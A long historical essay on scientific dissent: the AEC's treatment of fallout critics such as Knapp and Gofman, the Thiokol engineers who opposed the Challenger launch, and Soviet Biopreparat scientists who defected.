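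After the reversal, no legal finding of fraud on the court remains. That does not explain away the model letter, because an official who writes a dissenter's retraction for him is doing more than sharing new data, even if the data are good. The ranchers already knew Veenstra and Thompsett's original opinions, so the AEC could not suppress those opinions completely, but Trum's work made them count for much less in court.

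The cause of the sheep deaths remains uncertain. Two later reassessments, by scientists at Livermore and at the Battelle institute, supported the government's low estimate of the dose. In a third, the former AEC analyst Harold Knapp blamed fallout. All three used much the same method, but Knapp started from different assumptions about how much radiation had reached the flocks.

### Muller's paper and Pauling's petition

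Hermann Muller had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations. The AEC chose him to speak about genetic damage at the United Nations' 1955 Geneva conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy. It then withdrew his paper and told him the UN had done so. According to Indiana University Libraries' *Hermann J. Muller*, the decision came from Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner who distrusted Muller's political past. Muller had worked in the Soviet Union in the 1930s, though he left as an opponent of its official biology.

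Security concerns might explain why Muller was not invited, but not the lie about who had dropped him. His main scientific point was that mutations rise roughly in proportion to the total radiation dose, which a government summary from about that time treated as settled. *The Washington Post* put the story of the withdrawal on its front page, and the dispute drew more attention to radiation than a technical paper in Geneva probably would have. The next year Muller sat on a National Academy of Sciences panel that recommended limiting people's exposure to man-made radiation to protect their descendants.

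Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, did not work for the AEC, so he was an outside critic rather than a dissenter in the narrow sense. The State Department refused him a passport in 1952 because it suspected him of Communist sympathies, so he missed a scientific meeting in London. His passport difficulties lasted until late 1954, when he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and the department let him travel to Stockholm. The refusals came before his main campaign against fallout, so they are poor evidence of retaliation for it.

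In January 1958 Pauling gave the UN a petition for a test ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Two years later a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of people who had helped him collect signatures. He refused, and the senators did not punish him. The demand did not silence him, and he later received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1962. But when Foster offered Gofman the Livermore job, Gofman at first turned it down, citing the AEC's treatment of Pauling as one reason he didn't trust the agency.

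### Harold Knapp's iodine study

The AEC had concentrated on gamma rays from fallout on the ground and neglected iodine-131, which settles on pasture and reaches people through the milk of cows that graze there. The thyroid gland collects iodine, and a child's thyroid is so small that a modest amount of iodine-131 gives it a large dose.

Nobody had measured iodine-131 in milk during the early Nevada tests. Knapp, who worked in the AEC's fallout studies branch, later estimated it from gamma radiation readings. After several tests in 1962, scientists had recorded both the gamma radiation on the ground and the iodine in local milk. Knapp calculated the ratio between them and applied it to gamma readings from 1953. He estimated that infants in St. George, Utah, who drank local milk after the Harry test could have received 76 to 380 rads to the thyroid.

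In September 1962, Knapp sent a report on radioiodine, marked for official use only, to Charles Dunham, the head of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine. As Gofman remembered it, Dunham called him and several other scientists to Washington soon after Gofman started at Livermore. Dunham told them that Knapp's dose estimates were about a hundred times higher than the AEC had said anyone could receive, and that publishing them would make its officials look like liars. He asked the scientists to talk Knapp out of it. Instead, they checked the work, suggested small changes, and told Dunham they saw no reason to stop publication.

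This story depends on Gofman's memory three decades later, and by then he despised the AEC. But a letter to Dunham from Knapp (1963) confirms that Gofman was on a special committee that reviewed the study. In the letter, Knapp also answers criticisms by two AEC safety officials. He wrote it on June 27, 1963, from a new job at the Institute for Defense Analyses. It is unclear whether his move was related to the dispute.

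The AEC issued the study, which appeared in the record of congressional hearings that August. By then the United States had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, so the findings came too late to influence the decisions they concerned. Ordinary review and revision took up some of the eleven months since September 1962. If Gofman is right, though, Dunham tried to suppress the study and failed because the reviewers he had picked would not help him, and to his credit he accepted their judgment.

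AEC money did not always keep scientists quiet. Charles Mays, a physicist at an AEC-supported laboratory at the University of Utah, testified at the same hearings and urged a study of children who had drunk contaminated milk. In a later article he noted that his opinions were not the AEC's. Before the hearings he had calculated how many cancers to expect among Utah children, but he held the figures back. He did so mainly because he thought his dose estimates unreliable, though such caution could easily be mistaken for fear.

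### What Gofman and Tamplin calculated

Gofman eventually took the Livermore post, after telling the commissioners that he would not let them use secrecy to hide health risks. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman, who had supervised Gofman's doctorate, replied, "Jack, all we want is the truth." Gofman built a division of up to 150 people with about $3.5 million a year, and his colleague Arthur Tamplin led a group that gathered the world's research on radiation.

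Gofman and Tamplin's first serious quarrel with the AEC began when Tamplin corrected another critic, the physicist Ernest Sternglass, who had claimed that fallout had caused about 400,000 deaths among children. Tamplin put the figure at 4,000 at most. AEC officials did not object to his criticism of Sternglass, but they wanted him to publish in a specialized genetics journal rather than in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where the public would see it. Gofman accused them of wanting a whitewash.

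In October 1969 Gofman and Tamplin asked what would happen if everyone in the country received 0.17 rad a year, the federal limit on the public's average exposure from nuclear power and other peaceful uses of atomic energy.

They began by adding up the dose. Over 30 years, 0.17 rad a year comes to 5.1 rads. They then assumed that 100 rads would double a person's chance of cancer and that smaller doses would raise it in proportion, so each rad added 1 percent and 5.1 rads added about 5 percent. The United States had roughly 200 million people and about 320,000 cancer deaths a year. Their estimate was therefore:

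5.1 rads × 1% per rad × 320,000 deaths = about 16,000 extra deaths a year

Their worst case was a total of 32,000, which assumed that each rad did twice as much harm. They recommended cutting the limit by a factor of ten, to 0.017 rad.

The AEC's main objection was that no such exposure would ever occur. As Gofman recalled it, officials said they would never give people even a thousandth of a rad. He answered that a limit of 17 thousandths should then be no problem, and they replied that they weren't sure it left enough margin. The AEC was right that 16,000 was not a forecast, and people who quoted it as the toll of nuclear power misused it. But a safety limit defines what the government will allow, so it was fair to work out what this one allowed.

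The other dispute was over the science of small doses. They might do less harm than a straight line drawn down from large doses would suggest, since cells can repair some damage, or they might do none. Robley Evans of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied women who swallowed radium while painting watch dials, and saw no harm below 1,000 rads. In *Studies of Radium-Exposed Humans*, Gofman and Tamplin (1969) called the official reliance on such studies a fallacy. In *Response to Gofman and Tamplin* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1970), the AEC rejected their claim that the standards were inadequate. According to Gofman, John Totter, who had succeeded Dunham, called their work "ludicrous".

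Jesse Steinfeld, the US Surgeon General, took them more seriously. He told Senator Edmund Muskie, who had invited them to testify, that their approach was similar in principle to the one expert bodies used to set the standards, and he urged the government to re-evaluate them. A National Academy of Sciences committee did so in 1972, using nearly the same dose of 5 rem over 30 years. (For gamma rays a rem equals a rad.)

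| Estimate | Rise in cancer deaths | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gofman and Tamplin, 1969 | 5% | 16,000 |
| Academy committee, 1972, lowest | 1% | 3,000 |
| Academy committee, 1972, most likely | 2% | 6,000 |
| Academy committee, 1972, highest | 5% | 15,000 |

Gofman and Tamplin's figure was thus just above the top of the official range and nearly three times the official best estimate. This was a real disagreement among competent scientists.

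Later estimates moved closer to Gofman and Tamplin's. In 2007 the International Commission on Radiological Protection kept a working figure of about a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per sievert (100 rem). At that rate, if 200 million people each receive 0.0017 sievert a year, their combined dose of 340,000 person-sieverts would cause 17,000 deaths. The commission warns against counting deaths this way when doses are very small, because nobody can observe the effect directly. The comparison still shows that Gofman and Tamplin's risk per rad was well within what regulators later assumed.

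### What happened to them

After the October speech, Michael May, by then Livermore's director, told Gofman that reporters had caught the AEC unprepared. He asked for advance copies of future papers, and Gofman agreed on condition that nobody censor them. The next paper was one Tamplin had written for a symposium on nuclear power. Gofman said that May's deputy, Roger Batzel, crossed out nearly everything except the prepositions and conjunctions. Tamplin could give the original version only as a private citizen, at his own expense and without using the laboratory's secretaries.

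When the two men went to Washington to testify that November, Representative Chet Holifield, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told them that others had tried to hurt the program before. According to Gofman, Holifield said, "We got them, and we'll get you." At Livermore, colleagues stopped visiting Gofman's office. Two scientists came by separately in the evening to say that they agreed with his calculations but would not help because they feared for their jobs. This is a fairly clear chilling effect, though only Gofman reported it.

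In 1972 the AEC then removed the funding for 12 of Tamplin's 13 staff, according to The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, though Gofman remembered all 13 being cut. Gofman's own research on chromosomes and cancer cost $250,000 a year. Batzel told him that the AEC had asked the laboratory to cut it off in 1971, and that the laboratory had refused because the work was good. The AEC then threatened to take the same sum from the laboratory's budget, which could put other people out of work. Gofman applied to the National Cancer Institute, whose director sounded hopeful, but a lower official turned him down. He closed the program and returned to Berkeley, where he had kept his professorship.

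The AEC could say that it never fired or gagged either man. It debated them on television, and Livermore printed 250 copies of their 178 pages of testimony for Congress. A funding agency may change its priorities, but the chromosome project was not the work in dispute, and its own managers had praised it. Gofman recalled a telephone call in 1994 in which Seaborg said in his own defense that other commissioners had wanted to do worse and that he had "opted for lesser sanctions". If Seaborg said this, he was admitting retaliation. The loss of staff and money marginalized both men by leaving them without the means to do new research at Livermore.

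### Which warnings held up

Knapp's warning about milk has held up best. Scientists in St. Louis and Mays in Utah independently found that infants in St. George had also received large thyroid doses, though Mays's estimate of 68 rads was lower than most. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute concluded that the Nevada tests had spread iodine-131 across the country and that children who drank a lot of milk had received the largest doses. The number of cancers is much less certain. Mays had predicted between zero and 22 among Utah children.

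Muller was right that radiation causes mutations, but his fears for future generations now look too strong. Long-term studies of children born to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have not found a clear increase in inherited disease. *Muller misled the Pugwash Conference on radiation risks* (2024) argues that his 1957 talk to an international meeting of scientists was highly biased and contained errors.

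In 1971 the AEC made a concession on reactors by proposing much stricter limits on their releases, but the argument over small doses continued. The National Academy of Sciences released a report in May 1979, then withdrew its confidence in it because many committee members objected to the section on harm to exposed people. In the letter introducing *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), the Academy's president conceded that the report had "had a troubled history". Most regulators now assume as a precaution that every dose carries some risk, whereas Gofman came to believe that he had proved it.

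Gofman's later estimates were far more extreme. *Estimated Production of Human Lung Cancers by Plutonium from Worldwide Weapons-Test Fallout* predicted that a developed nuclear industry would cause 500,000 extra lung cancer deaths a year in the United States even if it contained 99.99 percent of its plutonium. That many deaths would have raised the country's death rate from all causes by a quarter. Critics disputed his premises, and the plutonium-fueled industry he had in mind was never built. The prediction made it easier for opponents to dismiss the much sounder calculation of 1969.

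## Shifting the burden of proof: the engineers before the Challenger launch

Unlike the AEC's critics, who argued with officials for years, the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger had one evening, January 27, 1986, to make their case. NASA managers listened to them for about two hours, questioned their data and let anyone speak who wanted to. The engineers lost anyway, largely because the managers began asking for proof that the rocket would fail instead of proof that it was safe.

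Most warnings rest on incomplete evidence, so the outcome often depends on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence suggests that a rocket has a one in eight chance of exploding. The launch is called off if the builders must show that the rocket is safe, but it goes ahead if critics must show that the rocket will explode, because it probably won't. Managers can switch from the first rule to the second without silencing anybody, and perhaps without noticing.

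The Challenger launch resembles the wartime cases because a crowded flight schedule made delay look damaging and doubt look like obstruction. But no enemy was forcing NASA to launch, and the engineers' data were not secret. Waiting a day for warmer weather would have done NASA very little harm, whereas Groves could at least argue that more people would die if his program were delayed.

### A joint that opened

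Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. The lower edge of each case fitted into a slot in the rim of the case below. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the first ring into the gap within a fraction of a second. If the first ring failed, the second was meant to seal the gap. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to move. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

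The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the problem to 1977. In a test that year, the joint bent open under pressure instead of closing, which loosened the rings' seal. Thiokol, the contractor, did not think this mattered much. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall center, said leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He wrote two memos that his branch chief signed, and the commission found no reply to either. The early dissenters therefore worked for NASA rather than Thiokol. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup, but the shuttle kept flying.

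### Boisjoly's warning

In January 1985 a shuttle took off after several unusually cold days in Florida, with its O-rings at an estimated 53°F. When Boisjoly inspected the recovered boosters, he found that hot gas had passed the first ring in two joints, which engineers call blow-by, and turned the grease behind it jet black. His colleague Arnold Thompson then squeezed an O-ring between two plates and pulled the plates apart at roughly the speed at which a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, while a booster builds up most of its pressure in about 0.6 seconds. At 50°F the ring had still not recovered when he ended the test after ten minutes.

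That June, Thiokol found that the first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed on an April flight, and that hot gas had eaten into the second. On July 31 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, that if the same thing happened in a joint between two cases, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. He warned of "loss of human life" and asked for a team to work on the problem.

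Lund responded to the warning by setting up the team in August. But that same month, managers from Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the shuttle could safely keep flying in the meantime. In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report with "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were delaying the team. He thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint, but by his own account he never told the right people.

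The report went to Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project. In December, McDonald asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the Rogers Commission that he did so because he was asked to. Marshall's engineering director had wanted old problems off the list.

### The teleconference

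On the afternoon of January 27, after high winds had postponed the launch by a day, Ebeling heard that the temperature at Cape Canaveral might fall to 18°F overnight. He gathered the engineers and telephoned McDonald, who was in Florida. McDonald passed on a forecast of about 26°F for the planned launch time and asked for a teleconference with NASA. He wanted Lund to make the recommendation as an engineering decision, not a program management one.

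According to testimony in the Rogers Commission's report, the main call began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. Boisjoly, speaking from Utah, argued that cold would slow the O-rings. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, but that it was "away from goodness". Another participant pointed out that blow-by had also occurred at 75°F, on a flight the previous October. Boisjoly answered that he had seen far more of it at 53°F. Lund then recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

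George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over the company's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, argued that the data did not change the case for flying. He later said that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the rule might have grounded the shuttle until April.

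Mulloy had some evidence on his side. In two tests at 30°F, an O-ring had sealed quickly enough, though in a test device and not a real joint. Thiokol had fired motors on the ground with their rings at 47°F to 50°F, and the seals had held. The coldest the engineers had seen in flight was 53°F, and nobody had calculated that the joint would fail below that. Mulloy expected anyone who wanted a new launch rule to justify it, while the engineers thought NASA should stay within its experience unless someone could justify leaving it.

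### The management hat

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol stayed off the line for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in Utah, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, then stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching.

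Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, decided the matter among themselves. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much material as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first one failed. But Marshall had stopped counting on the second ring as a backup in 1982.

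Lund later explained that he had changed his mind because he felt he had to prove that the motors were not ready to fly, whereas Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that they were. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified, and he realized only days later that the roles had switched. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have met this standard. Five of Challenger's six joints between cases held the next morning, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that they would all fail would have been wrong.

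Some participants denied that the burden of proof had shifted. Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) quote Russell as saying that the call seemed to him very much like an ordinary flight readiness review. Hardy said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Mason testified that Hardy's remark about being appalled had made little difference to him. Lund had an obvious motive for blaming Marshall after the accident, but he was the one who changed his recommendation, and Boisjoly, who had opposed him that night, described the same shift in the burden of proof. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

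### Silence on the line

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out the reasons for launching. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects and was Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Boisjoly had been listening in Utah. He testified that he had had his say and that managers were entitled to decide after hearing an engineer's advice. By this account, he kept quiet out of deference, not fear of punishment. According to GlobalSpec, he wrote in his notebook that night that he hoped the launch would not end in catastrophe. McDonald kept arguing in person with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida, where the others could not hear him. He told them he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. He also refused to sign Thiokol's written recommendation, which Kilminster signed instead.

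William Lucas, Marshall's director, learned early the next morning that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed the launch. He also saw Kilminster's signed recommendation and considered the matter settled. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers were against it. Hardy and Reinartz might also have learned this if someone at Thiokol in Utah had mentioned it on the call.

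The objection also went no higher than Marshall. Reinartz's deputy had suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager in Houston, but Reinartz decided not to. Around 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships waiting to recover the boosters, and neither mentioned the O-rings. Aldrich later testified that he had known nothing of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters.

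Mulloy argued that the problem belonged at his level, that he had resolved it there, and that the launch broke no written rule about joint temperature. Managers settled many technical questions without involving Aldrich, but few of those questions began with a contractor advising against a launch. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Marshall's managers then suppressed the objection by not passing it to the officials with final authority, even if they thought they were only sparing those officials a question that was already settled. The Interim Committee's secretary had given a similar reason for not forwarding the Szilard petition to Truman.

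Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. on January 28. The air had warmed to 36°F, according to Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

### What the earlier flights showed

Before Challenger, NASA had recovered and inspected the boosters from 23 flights. Seven had O-ring damage in the joints between cases. Those seven flights alone show no clear link between damage and temperature. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had two damaged rings, but so did one at 75°F, and the five flights in between had one each.

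The pattern appears only when the 16 undamaged flights are included. The counts below come from the data in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (Simonoff, 1999).

| Joint temperature | Flights inspected | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–69°F | 6 | 0 |
| 70–75°F | 8 | 3 |
| 76–81°F | 5 | 0 |

All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. (The Rogers Commission gives 3 of 20, because it includes a flight whose boosters sank.) If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is:

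7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 = about 0.004, or 1 in 250

Grouping the flights after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence somewhat, but it is still strong.

Accounts differ on whether a plot of only the damaged flights misled anyone that night. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley wrote in 1989, in an introduction that Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, that such a plot played an important role in the discussion. Simonoff writes that two Thiokol employees made a table of only the damaged flights afterwards, to illustrate the reasoning, and that the charts sent to NASA were even less informative. His version fits better with the engineers' statement that they knew the ring temperature for only two flights, at 53°F and 75°F. Both of those flights had damage, so comparing them has the same flaw as the plot.

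Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that a launch at 31°F, the forecast temperature they used, had at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic failure in one of these joints. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced the chance to about 2 percent. Before the accident, NASA's management had estimated the chance of a fatal accident at 1 in 100,000.

Simonoff's much larger figure of 96 percent is instead the chance that any particular ring would be damaged, and most damaged rings had still sealed. He left out the October 1985 flight at 75°F as an outlier, but his formula for all 23 flights gives about 82 percent. Every such estimate extends a trend far beyond the data, because no shuttle had flown with its joints below 53°F. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call this an "enormous extrapolation".

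A 13 percent risk of disaster would have stopped the launch if Thiokol had needed to show that the boosters were safe. But Lund thought he had to show that the joints would fail, and there was still an 87 percent chance that they would hold.

### Tufte's charge against the engineers

Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, put much of the blame on the engineers' charts in his book *Visual Explanations* (1997). The engineers had the right theory, he wrote, but none of their 13 charts plotted damage against temperature, and the charts left out the temperatures of 22 of the 24 earlier flights. He argued that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing a correct plot.

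Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn such a plot. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures, along with much other data, and received nothing. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough. On the January 1985 flight, the air had reached 64°F by launch, but the rings were still at about 53°F after days in the cold. Tufte's plot, they say, mixes air and ring temperatures. It also combines every kind of damage in one score, whereas the engineers were worried about blow-by in particular. Blow-by had left a small patch of light gray soot at 75°F and much longer arcs of black soot at 53°F.

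Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the missing temperatures are a strong answer to the claim that he and his colleagues overlooked data they already had. Tufte is right that two damaged flights made a weak argument and that the undamaged ones mattered. The Rogers Commission blamed both NASA and Thiokol for never analyzing the full record, though they had a year to do so after the cold flight. The claim that a better chart would certainly have stopped the launch is less convincing. The engineers had already persuaded Lund and Kilminster to recommend against launching with the charts they had, and Hardy said he would respect that recommendation. A clear plot might have helped Lund hold his position when Marshall pushed back, but it could not have proved that a failure would occur.

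### How damage became normal

The Rogers Commission described a flawed decision process in which senior officials lacked crucial information and Marshall tended to contain problems instead of reporting them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes a disastrous mistake by people following their organization's normal practices. She had worked on corporate misconduct and had expected to find more of it, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

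She called this process the "normalization of deviance", in which people in an organization gradually come to accept conditions or behavior that outsiders would see as plainly abnormal. Hond (2025) explains in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the engineers would find a problem with the O-rings, work out a cause and make a repair. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

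The record of the O-rings fits this description well. The designers had expected no erosion. After hot gas removed 0.053 inches from a ring in 1981, engineers calculated that erosion could never exceed 0.090 inches in that type of joint. Tests showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5 percent. Later tests raised that limit to 0.125 inches. Then the nozzle ring on the April 1985 flight lost 0.171 inches. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal notice that the problem had to be resolved or explained before the next flight, and then waived it for six flights in a row. He justified this by blaming the damage on a weak leak test that Thiokol had since strengthened. But the stronger test also blew more holes in the putty, and he agreed that these holes were the main cause of erosion.

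Feynman called this way of accepting risk "a kind of Russian roulette", so the Rogers Commission had already recognized much of the pattern. The commission and Vaughan disagree mainly about blame. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book, she found that nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with lives. Hardy's refusal to launch without Thiokol's agreement supports her view of the managers' intentions. Boisjoly, too, had been comfortable with flying in normal weather because tests showed that the second ring would probably seal just after ignition.

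Her claim about the rules is less convincing. The Rogers Commission found that NASA required its centers to report launch constraints to the program manager in Houston, and Marshall never reported this one. But normalization helps explain why the burden of proof shifted so easily. By January 1986, flying with damaged O-rings was routine, so the people who wanted to stop seemed to be making an unusual demand.

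### What happened to McDonald and Boisjoly

McDonald told the Rogers Commission about the teleconference within weeks of the accident, and he and Boisjoly both testified against their employer's decision. Thiokol then removed McDonald from his post and shut Boisjoly out of much of the work on a new joint. At a hearing in May 1986, Rogers told the company's executives that the two men should have been promoted, not demoted. Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced a resolution threatening to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts over its treatment of them.

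Thiokol gave way, putting McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint and later making him a vice president. A company executive told a House committee that Thiokol was proud of the employees who had testified and that its policy of openness would continue. The timing of the demotions still makes retaliation the most likely explanation for them. Thiokol's managers had stopped supporting their engineers in January partly because the company depended on NASA contracts, and a threat to those contracts later helped restore McDonald's career.

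Congress could intervene because the testimony became public within weeks, whereas the government took thirteen years to declassify Szilard's petition. NASA eventually adopted a formal procedure for dissenting opinions.

Some colleagues and neighbors blamed Boisjoly for putting their jobs at risk, and he went on sick leave and never returned to Thiokol. He sued the company, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 1988. The same year, the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. He spent much of the rest of his life lecturing to engineering students about the launch.

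## Defection as the only outlet: the Soviet Biopreparat program

A Soviet scientist who objected to biological weapons in 1986 had no independent court, legislature or press to turn to, and could not leave the country without permission. Roger Boisjoly, by contrast, could testify before a public commission, sue his employer and lecture about the launch he had opposed. Soviet law treated refusing to return from abroad as treason, which could be punished by death. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989 despite this risk. Kanatzhan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and changed his name to Ken Alibek.

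### A program the state could not admit to

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972 and declared when ratifying it in 1975 that it had no such weapons, although it had run a biological weapons program since 1928 and was expanding it. In a 2013 presentation for the University of Maryland, Milton Leitenberg summarized the history of the program he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas (*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, 2012). He pointed out that American and Soviet negotiators had removed a ban on research and a verification system from the British draft of the treaty. Other countries therefore had no right to inspect suspected laboratories.

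According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the program was even more secret than the Soviet nuclear program because it was about to become illegal. Soviet leaders could boast of their missiles but could not acknowledge this program at all. Biopreparat, its civilian front, secretly answered to the 15th Directorate, a small group in the military's General Staff. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts 47 facilities in the non-military part of the program.

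Scientists had helped start the expansion. Around 1971, several leading biologists told the Communist Party leadership that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. Zilinskas thinks they were not particularly interested in weapons but wanted money for modern genetics, in which the Soviet Union was far behind, and knew the military could get it for them.

Officials who defended the program said the United States was doing the same. President Nixon had ended the American program in November 1969, but Soviet officials had some reason to doubt this. Until mid-1971, American intelligence fed them disinformation, including a claim that a secret American program had survived Nixon's decision. Leitenberg calls this operation "inconceivably stupid", though he found no mention of it in the available Politburo documents. Even a sincere fear of American cheating would not have justified the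 Soviet program, because the treaty allowed a country to withdraw on three months' notice if its supreme interests were in danger.

### Cover stories for the staff

Biopreparat gave its own employees false accounts of their work, which officials called legends. The open legend, also told to local residents, was that an institute did civilian research. About 15 percent of the work was civilian, to make this believable. Employees with more access were told a closed legend, that the institute was developing defenses against other countries' biological weapons. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance.

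The KGB, the Soviet security service, had two departments in every institute to handle security, records and all communications. Its officers gave occasional briefings on the American threat but never presented evidence for it.

Scientists at the military's institutes knew about the treaty, and their superiors told them that the Americans were violating it. Biopreparat's scientists said that nobody had told them about the treaty. *Pravda* had reported that it was in force but did not print its main prohibitions. Their claim is therefore plausible, but it is harder to believe that they did not know the purpose of their work. Igor Domaradskij, the scientist who headed Biopreparat's research council, said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand it.

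Biopreparat's cover stories, known as legends, did more to prevent dissent than the Manhattan Project's need-to-know rules because they gave staff a false reason to approve of the work. A technician who believed she was protecting Soviet citizens from an American attack had no reason to object. If she guessed the truth, she could not safely ask a colleague whether he had guessed it too.

### Pasechnik's escape

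In 1974 or 1975 the authorities offered Pasechnik, a physicist and biologist in his late thirties, an institute of his own in Leningrad. According to his Irish Times obituary, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, he had an unlimited budget to equip it and recruit 400 of the country's best scientists. He expected to do basic research that could compete with the West's. Officially the institute worked on vaccines and crop protection, but its real task was to help make biological weapons more effective.

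In his first interview, with Urban in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993), Pasechnik said that nobody told him directly why the institute existed and that he worked it out from top-secret documents he received as director. He said he did not learn that the work violated a treaty until he had left the Soviet Union. According to the obituary, he repeatedly tried to move some of the research to civilian purposes and grew more distressed as the weapons work continued.

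Vladimir Pasechnik defected in October 1989 while traveling abroad for work. Urban writes that Pasechnik was on a business trip to Britain, but later accounts say he walked into the British embassy in Paris, asked for asylum and was in England within hours. He said he defected out of "disgust" with the work and a desire to help stop it. He could describe his own institute in detail and the rest of Biopreparat in outline, including how its main institutes divided the work.

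British officials treated Pasechnik's story with caution at first because they knew little about him. They and the Americans then decided to settle the matter quietly with Moscow. The US government had reported every year since 1984 that the Soviet Union had an offensive program, but the British press did not print Pasechnik's name until January 1993. His objection had reached people with the power to act on it, but they kept most of it from the public for more than three years because they feared that a scandal would weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, while he was negotiating large cuts in other weapons.

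### Pressure on Gorbachev

On May 15, 1990, the American and British governments formally accused Moscow of violating the treaty. Biopreparat and the commission that oversaw weapons production drafted a denial, and Alibek took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov told him he knew what Alibek did and that nothing in the document was true. In his memoir, Alibek called the document a lie from beginning to end.

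That month Lev Zaikov, the Party secretary responsible for the defense industry, described the program to Gorbachev in a three-page memorandum that contained some falsehoods. Gorbachev still told Western leaders that he would look into their allegations, and later told them that there was no such program. Leitenberg argues that Gorbachev did so because the KGB controlled what he heard, the military lied to him, and by 1991 he was too weak politically to confront either.

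Pasechnik's defection only partly explains what changed. The Politburo had been discussing biological weapons since November 1986, because it expected a treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. It set an 18-month timetable for destroying the stockpiles, which the Defense Ministry and Biopreparat managed to extend into 1990. Advanced research continued throughout. After Pasechnik left, Western governments could ask about particular institutes, and in 1991 the Soviet government let American and British experts visit some of them, though their hosts still lied about what they were seeing.

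### Alibek changes his mind

In December 1991 Alibek, an army colonel born in Kazakhstan, joined a Soviet delegation on a return visit to the United States. He told Frontline in *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that he had strongly believed in a secret American program until he saw that the old facilities, the only ones Soviet intelligence knew of, were abandoned. General Valentin Yevstigneev, the head of the 15th Directorate, had warned his subordinates in the delegation that he would fire them if they found no evidence of an American program. Alibek reported that there was none, and resigned from the army in January 1992 and from Biopreparat in February.

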